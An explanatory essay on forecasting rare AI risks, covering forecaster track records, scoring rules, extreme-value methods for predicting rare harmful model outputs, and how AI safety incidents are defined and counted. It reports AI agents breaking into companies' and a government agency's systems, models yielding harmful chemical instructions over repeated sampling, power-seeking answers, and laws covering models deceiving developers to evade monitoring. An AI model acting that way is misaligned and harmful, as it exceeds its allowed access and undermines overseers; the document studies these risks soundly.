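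Both groups also expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In these examples the experts always expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Two groups can therefore be equally accurate overall but differ widely on particular subjects, so someone judging a forecast about AI should look at the forecaster's record on AI.

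### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks, none of them statistically significant. Even if accuracy on ordinary questions showed whom to trust about catastrophes, adopting the most accurate participants' long-run forecasts would help a reader only if those participants agreed with one another more than with everyone else.

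The tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on the short-run questions, so their overall scores give no reason to prefer either number.

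Short-run accuracy and long-run estimates could still be related despite a correlation near zero. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and scores from 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14. So far, short-run accuracy in the tournament hasn't shown whose long-run estimates to trust, but a longer record might.

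The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Neither answer would directly test anyone's estimate of extinction risk, since a person can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe.

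### The AI Digest survey

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

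| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
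| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted results on several tests of AI ability fairly closely but were much further off on revenue and public concern. Their accuracy on one kind of question didn't carry over to others about the same technology in the same year. Epoch AI suggests that better data on AI's real-world effects would help, because forecasters had less to extrapolate from than for benchmarks.

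The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI calls this an underestimate, but one event happening after a 30% forecast is weak evidence of an error. The question of whether the persuasion rating would rise had no outcome because OpenAI removed the category.

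People who expected machines to match human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so here too short-run accuracy did not favour either view of the long run. The survey also gives no direct evidence about small probabilities, because most questions asked for a best guess and the median answers to the few probability questions were between 30% and 65%.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress year after year. One of its examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. It reports two explanations from forecasting researchers. One is that the misses are a single run of bad luck, since advances in different AI abilities tend to happen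 at the same time. The other is that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, though it works well elsewhere.

If forecasters were merely unlucky, their good records on other subjects still support the 0.5% forecast, but if their usual method fails on AI, those records support it much less. The AI Digest results don't show which explanation is right, because people who expect rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress whether or not their method is better.

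### Whether AI models match superforecasters

The same argument from a track record now comes up for forecasts by AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

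"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal" because, as with a calibration check, failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. For Cassi AI's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

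Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and plans a new human round in autumn 2026.

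Good Judgment also doubts whether the market questions require much judgment. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a system could approach with a sports database. The AI systems may also be copying the market prices. Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices.

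According to Good Judgment, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but that outcome favours a forecast of 100% over one of 92% by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 to 1. Even 50 correct forecasts of 100% would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three, and so could not show that the forecaster was right to ignore small risks.

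Dominus, who calculated the score for copying ForecastBench's market prices, also tested whether any forecaster had beaten those prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, some forecasters would appear to beat the market by luck. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring each one better would pick out about 13 on average.

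Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. That makes it reasonable to think they have some skill beyond the market's. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 resolved market questions. Their Brier score on those questions was 0.083, against the market's 0.100.

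Even a clear win on those questions would not test a 0.5% forecast. Suppose a forecaster had given all 57 events a 0.5% chance, and none happened. That outcome has a 75% chance if 0.5% is right and a 32% chance if the true figure is 2%, so it is only 2.4 times as likely under the lower figure. Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many policy questions about AI risk are conditional.

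### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a reliable model of how the event would come about, or personal judgment backed by a track record. They think none of these works for extinction from AI. It has no close precedent, and nobody has a tested model of it. A record of forecasting elections doesn't support a forecast of extinction, just as it wouldn't support a forecast that aliens will land within a year.

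Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scores can't detect forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better log score than G, and a trillion for a better Brier score.

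Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Each forecaster's score depends mainly on which events they happened to get, and this noise is much larger than the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on those with a true probability below 1%. F would then need about 100,000 questions for the Brier score and 140,000 for the log score. Only 1% of these would have a true probability below 1%, so a test of only such questions would need about 1,000 to 1,400.

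Extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. As in the Shuttle example, about 300 questions without an event would favour a forecast of one in a million over one of 1% by 20 to 1. Scoring rules can therefore show that someone exaggerates small risks, if that person makes hundreds of comparable forecasts. Nobody can make such a set of forecasts about human extinction, and if extinction happened, nobody could score the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore depends more on the lack of comparable cases than on a weakness in scoring.

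They also argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because the log score penalizes forecasts that are too low much more than ones that are too high. They explain more precisely in a footnote that proper scores reward reporting the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the mean is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. The mean is the forecaster's overall probability that the event will happen, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. But the mean depends heavily on the highest figure in the range, which is usually the hardest to justify.

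Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. A group with such a bias would not discover its error after a few events, the way election forecasters would after a few elections. On long-run questions, the tournament's participants predicted one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, lets organizers reward participants without waiting decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it can't correct a bias everyone shares, and that future participants may start from the published medians.

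AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026 with a preface that limits its claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and they support quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. They object to probabilities of existential risk from AI, which they say don't come from any validated method. The original essay accepts that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task.

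### Replies to the argument

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, replies that policymakers will act on beliefs about the future whether or not anyone attaches numbers to them. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but readers can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a million.

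Stating forecasts as numbers also makes contradictions between them visible. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. A reader can find this error without a track record, but correcting it would not show which of the three numbers was wrong.

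Hickman also defends forecasts of events without clear precedents. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by January 28 and to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is a good example of forecasters responding to evidence, but it is a single case in which the event happened, and all the forecasts were far above 0.5%.

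Her third argument is that short-run questions about AI can show who understands the technology better. If someone who claims AI is mostly hype is repeatedly surprised by how fast it improves, readers have reason to doubt the claim. This use of a track record is narrower and more plausible than judging a catastrophe forecast by the forecaster's record on elections, but it still supports only part of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gets 0.1% by multiplying a 20% chance of a powerful new system, a 10% chance that its developers lose control of it, and a 5% chance that this leads to catastrophe. A good record on AI milestones supports the 20% but not the 5%.

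Aryeh Englander raises another objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay first appeared. He asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, so better forecasting scores can't settle the disagreement. Someone who puts more weight on avoiding disaster could place the burden on AI developers instead.

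### Extrapolating from small harms to large ones

Forecasters can sometimes support a small probability by counting smaller events of the same kind, rather than relying on their own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear tests and some physics help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture.

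A common model for such data is a power law, in which the share of events larger than *x* times some minimum size is *x*^(−α). Suppose a record of 100 accidents above the minimum gives an estimate of α = 1. The model implies that one accident in 10,000 will be at least 10,000 times the minimum size. But with 100 accidents, the 95% range for α is about 0.8 to 1.2.

| Value of α | Share of accidents at least 100 times the minimum | Share at least 10,000 times the minimum |
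|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 63,000 |

Even if the power law is exactly right, the highest estimate at 10,000 times the minimum is 40 times the lowest. But the law may not be exactly right, and a record of small accidents can't show whether it continues far beyond the largest of them. Ordinary scores similarly can't assess the far tail of a forecast.

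The asteroid estimate is credible because small and large asteroids follow the same physics. AI harms have more varied causes. A thousand cases of chatbots giving bad medical advice may help estimate how often such advice will kill, but they are poor evidence about whether an AI system could escape its developers' control. Counts of small harms can even mislead. If a company fixes the faults that cause frequent minor accidents but leaves a rare dangerous one, its accident count will fall while the risk of disaster stays the same.

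A moderately bad accident may also lead to new rules that prevent a worse one, in which case the extrapolation is too high. This problem doesn't arise with asteroids, because earlier impacts don't affect the paths of later ones. Extrapolation across severities is therefore most useful when it covers a single kind of failure with a known cause, the severities are close together, and the safeguards stay the same.

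### Predicting rare model behaviours from small tests

AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that did not appear in the test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they studied.

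Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one in a thousand further attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability, *p*. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Estimate *p* for each query in the test.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
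3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points.
5. For a release with *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, so that ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert ψ back into a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor.

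Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.001% and the highest is 0.1%. For simplicity, the table uses a line through these two points instead of one fitted to all ten.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8.3% |

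No query in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, but the line forecasts an 8.3% chance for the worst of 100,000 queries. This forecast is sensitive to the highest points. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.05%, the forecast would have been 3.6%.

Besides the risk from the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer across all the queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.002% chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

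### How accurate the extreme-value forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the setting that used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

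The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), which is larger than one might expect from these percentages. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (on the log scale, (1.7 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

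For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average errors were small, but the researchers warned that these choices may not match the model's behaviour in open-ended tasks.

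Unlike a record on elections, these checks test the actual extrapolation, from a small sample of queries to a larger one of the same kind. The larger samples were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. People trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, which the forecast doesn't account for.

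### Later methods

Several later papers try to measure the small probabilities more accurately or with fewer samples. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict what a model will do over many attempts by using more of a limited number of samples on harder problems. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives any harmful answer, rather than how often it gives one fixed sentence.

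Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. They sample answers from this copy and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the copy was. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original was a thousand times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated rate for the original is 0.02%. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

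Their results show that testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model made by Meta, gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had complied at least once with 74%. Small changes in wording also mattered. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 5 in a trillion of giving a harmful answer to one request, but 0.15% for a reworded version.

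Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so this was a much easier test than forecasting for thousands of times as many queries. A random split would also usually put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and uses another AI model to classify answers as harmful.

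The approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works inside the model. The paper describes this approach as suited to precise estimates for individual rare events, and the forecasting approach as better for anticipating when failures will appear at scale.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a dangerous answer using only a model's answers. A program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts that produce worse answers, and repeats. It then multiplies the shares that pass each round by the share of the final group that reaches the danger level. If 10% pass each of three rounds and 20% of the final group reach that level, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

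Eshra and colleagues could use as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. But the estimate applies to their random prompts, and it changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They warn against reading it as the rate among real users. To estimate that rate, a developer would need a realistic sample of users' queries, and the researchers note that OpenAI's simulations of real use lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

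## What counts as an AI safety incident and who counts them

During a test in May 2026, a version of Google's AI model Gemini got into the computer systems of three companies. Google confirmed this only in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anyone scoring a forecast of AI safety incidents for the first half of 2026 has to decide whether the break-in counts, whether it counts once or three times, and what to do about a record that closed before the public knew about it.

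An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. This definition sets no threshold, and the organizations and laws that count incidents use very different ones.

### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors work from news stories, court filings and other open sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The system is implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. A small harm, such as a court filing that had to be corrected, may qualify, but a chatbot outage that only annoys users does not, even if it affects thousands of them.

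The editors generally count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They count it if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A forecaster who wants to learn from near misses, as Feynman did with the Shuttle, therefore won't find most of the cases in which built-in safeguards prevented harm.

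The database files hazards that haven't yet harmed anyone as "issues", separate from incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), after a backlog had built up of reports that didn't meet the criteria for incidents. They also introduced the "variant", a new incident that closely resembles an earlier one involving the same system.

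The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Each day a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort those about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

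The OECD gives two figures for AI incidents and hazards, about 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another. Even the lower figure is about six times the rate at which the AI Incident Database grew in mid-2026.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legal website CounselStack reproduces the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

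- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

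A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An autonomous cyberattack that cost $900 million and hurt nobody would not count as a catastrophe.

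Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the reporting section of the law on CounselStack. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. Even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

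New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident, with the same thresholds. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The yearly summaries start in 2028.

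The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

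A hiring system that illegally discriminated against applicants could meet this definition but would not meet California's. DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. But an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Anyone writing a forecasting question about the number of EU reports before those dates has to establish who was required to file them.

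For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most powerful class in the EU's rules, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Providers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

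| Source of the count | What triggers an entry | Who reports | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Anyone; editors decide | No deadline | Every incident and its sources |
| OECD monitor | Harm or a plausible hazard in the news | Software | Usually within days of the news | Every entry, with an AI-written summary |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers; the public may | 15 days from discovery | Yearly summary from 2027 |
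| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Providers | 2 to 15 days for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Individual reports go to authorities |

### The same break-in under different thresholds

The Gemini break-in fits the AI Incident Database's definition fairly easily, because a model entered the systems of real companies. To count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, it would have to involve death or injury, more than $1 billion in damage, or the model deceiving Google.

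New York's first version of the RAISE Act might have included it. That text, also on CounselStack, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state repealed that text and replaced it with the present one before any of it took effect. A forecaster who predicted in 2025 how many incidents developers would report under the RAISE Act could have been wrong about the number despite being right about AI, because the legislature changed what developers have to report.

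Few people would dispute an event that met a high threshold. But years may pass without one, and a record with no events can't distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% without hundreds of comparable questions. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues chose a similar threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper describes such an attack as something still to come.

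The same article says that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A lower threshold for what counts as an incident gives forecasters far more events to learn from, but most of them are weak evidence about disasters. Asking the same question at two or three thresholds lets forecasters build a track record on the lower ones.

### How counts go wrong

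The most serious problem with both public databases is that they include only incidents that attract attention. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organizations to be underrepresented. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly describes its subject as patterns in media coverage.

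An editor's interests can influence which incidents a database includes as much as press coverage does. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo. After reports of manipulated media around an election there, Atherton searched local coverage and worked backward. The search recorded incidents that the international press had missed, but it doesn't show that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen in Kosovo.

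Most of those incidents also happened before the months when the database added them. Of the first 122 in the batch, only 41 are dated May to July 2026, and the oldest is dated 2020. Another 37 are dated 2025, so a 2025 total compiled before May 2026 would have left them out. RockCyber, a security company, cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Late additions like these can change both totals, and the increase reflects how hard editors searched as well as what AI systems did.

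Counting news reports instead of events inflates the total. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a database of just over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them, or about four reports per incident. The database's editors attach a later lawsuit or regulator's finding to the original incident. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

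The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,000 entries in November 2026. On November 12 it listed what looks like the same story twice, about suspected cheating with smart glasses in a South Korean tax accountants' exam. It also listed a lawsuit against five AI companies as a new incident, although the suit was about earlier cyberattacks and other harms. It classified a speech by a US Federal Reserve governor on the risk to jobs as a hazard. Anyone using the monitor to estimate a base rate would have to remove such entries first.

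The same events can also be classified differently over time. In November 2024 the OECD switched from traditional machine-learning methods to language models for classifying incidents, and it has been relabelling older entries to match. A jump in the count around that date could come from the new method. Anyone writing a forecasting question that relies on a database should therefore name the version of the definitions it uses and save a dated copy of the data.

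### Language models as classifiers

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by severity, cause and other features. To test this, the researchers asked two experts to classify 10 incidents independently under five schemes, then agree on a consensus answer for each rating. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models' answers with that consensus.

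For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. It squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

The two experts' agreement score was only 0.31 for severity, which MIT calls "fair", and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, which it calls "moderate". If experts reading the same reports disagree this much about an incident's severity, a forecasting question about "serious" incidents needs a threshold that depends less on judgment, such as a number of deaths.

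Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, but four of the eight had negative scores on the EU risk level. After MIT rewrote the instructions for that scheme, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes.

This success is weaker evidence than it sounds. MIT improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents on which it tested them, though it plans to hold back other incidents for a later check. With one rating per incident, changing one answer moves the exact-match rate by 10 percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because the experts' score measures agreement between two fallible people, while each model was compared with a consensus the experts reached after discussing their mistakes. A model could equal the experts' score and still be less accurate than either of them.

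The models also sometimes gave different ratings when they rated the same incident three times. Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model.

Small classification errors distort counts most in rare categories. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 10 are catastrophic. A model correctly labels 9 of the 10 but also labels 2% of the other 990 as catastrophic. The count is then about 29, of which 20 are mistakes. If a better model reduces the false labels to 1%, the count falls to about 19, and catastrophes seem to have dropped by a third though the incidents are the same. People should check every incident that a model places in a rare category, which takes little work because there are few of them. Checking a sample of the rest would give an estimate of how many the model missed.

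### Incidents that come to light months later

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, a public health insurance programme. The government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026). Google confirmed the Gemini break-in about four months after the test.

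Suppose a forecasting site had asked, "Will an AI agent enter the computer systems of a company or government without permission by June 30, 2026?" Judging only by these two cases, the answer depends on how the question treats news that comes out after that date.

| Wording | Status on July 1 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens and becomes public by June 30 | No | No |
| The event happens by June 30, and reports count until December 31 | Open | Yes |
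| The event happens by June 30, with no rule about reports | Probably resolved as no | Yes, if someone corrects it |

With no rule about reports, the question should have resolved as yes because the event had happened. The question was about whether the event would happen, not whether the public would know about it. A site that resolved it as no in July should have corrected the answer in September. Without the correction, a low forecast would be scored as if it had been right.

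The second wording is the best of the three because everyone knows in advance how long the wait will be. A six-month wait would have included both cases, but it would miss an incident that a company discovers or admits only after a year. The first wording gives a quick and clear answer, but that answer depends partly on how fast companies disclose incidents. A company could make the answer "no" by not disclosing an incident until July.

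Legal reporting deadlines don't ensure that incidents are counted in the year they happened. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may be months after it happened, and the report is confidential. The yearly summaries in both states cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, regardless of when they happened. An incident in November that officials review in February will appear in the next year's summary. The summaries are aggregated and anonymized, so a question writer may not be able to tell which year an incident happened in.

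Forecasters can allow for late reports if they can estimate the share of incidents still unreported. Suppose past records show that only 40% of a year's incidents become public by the end of that year. Four known incidents then suggest about ten in total (4/0.4). If none are known, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 for the expected number of publicly known incidents, but 7.5 for all incidents (3/0.4). The 40% is uncertain because nobody can count the incidents that never become public, and a new reporting law or a scandal can change how quickly companies disclose incidents.

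### One event or several

Models from Google and Meta both broke into companies during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The two cases could count as four incidents (one per company entered), two (one per model) or one (a problem with the contractor's tests).

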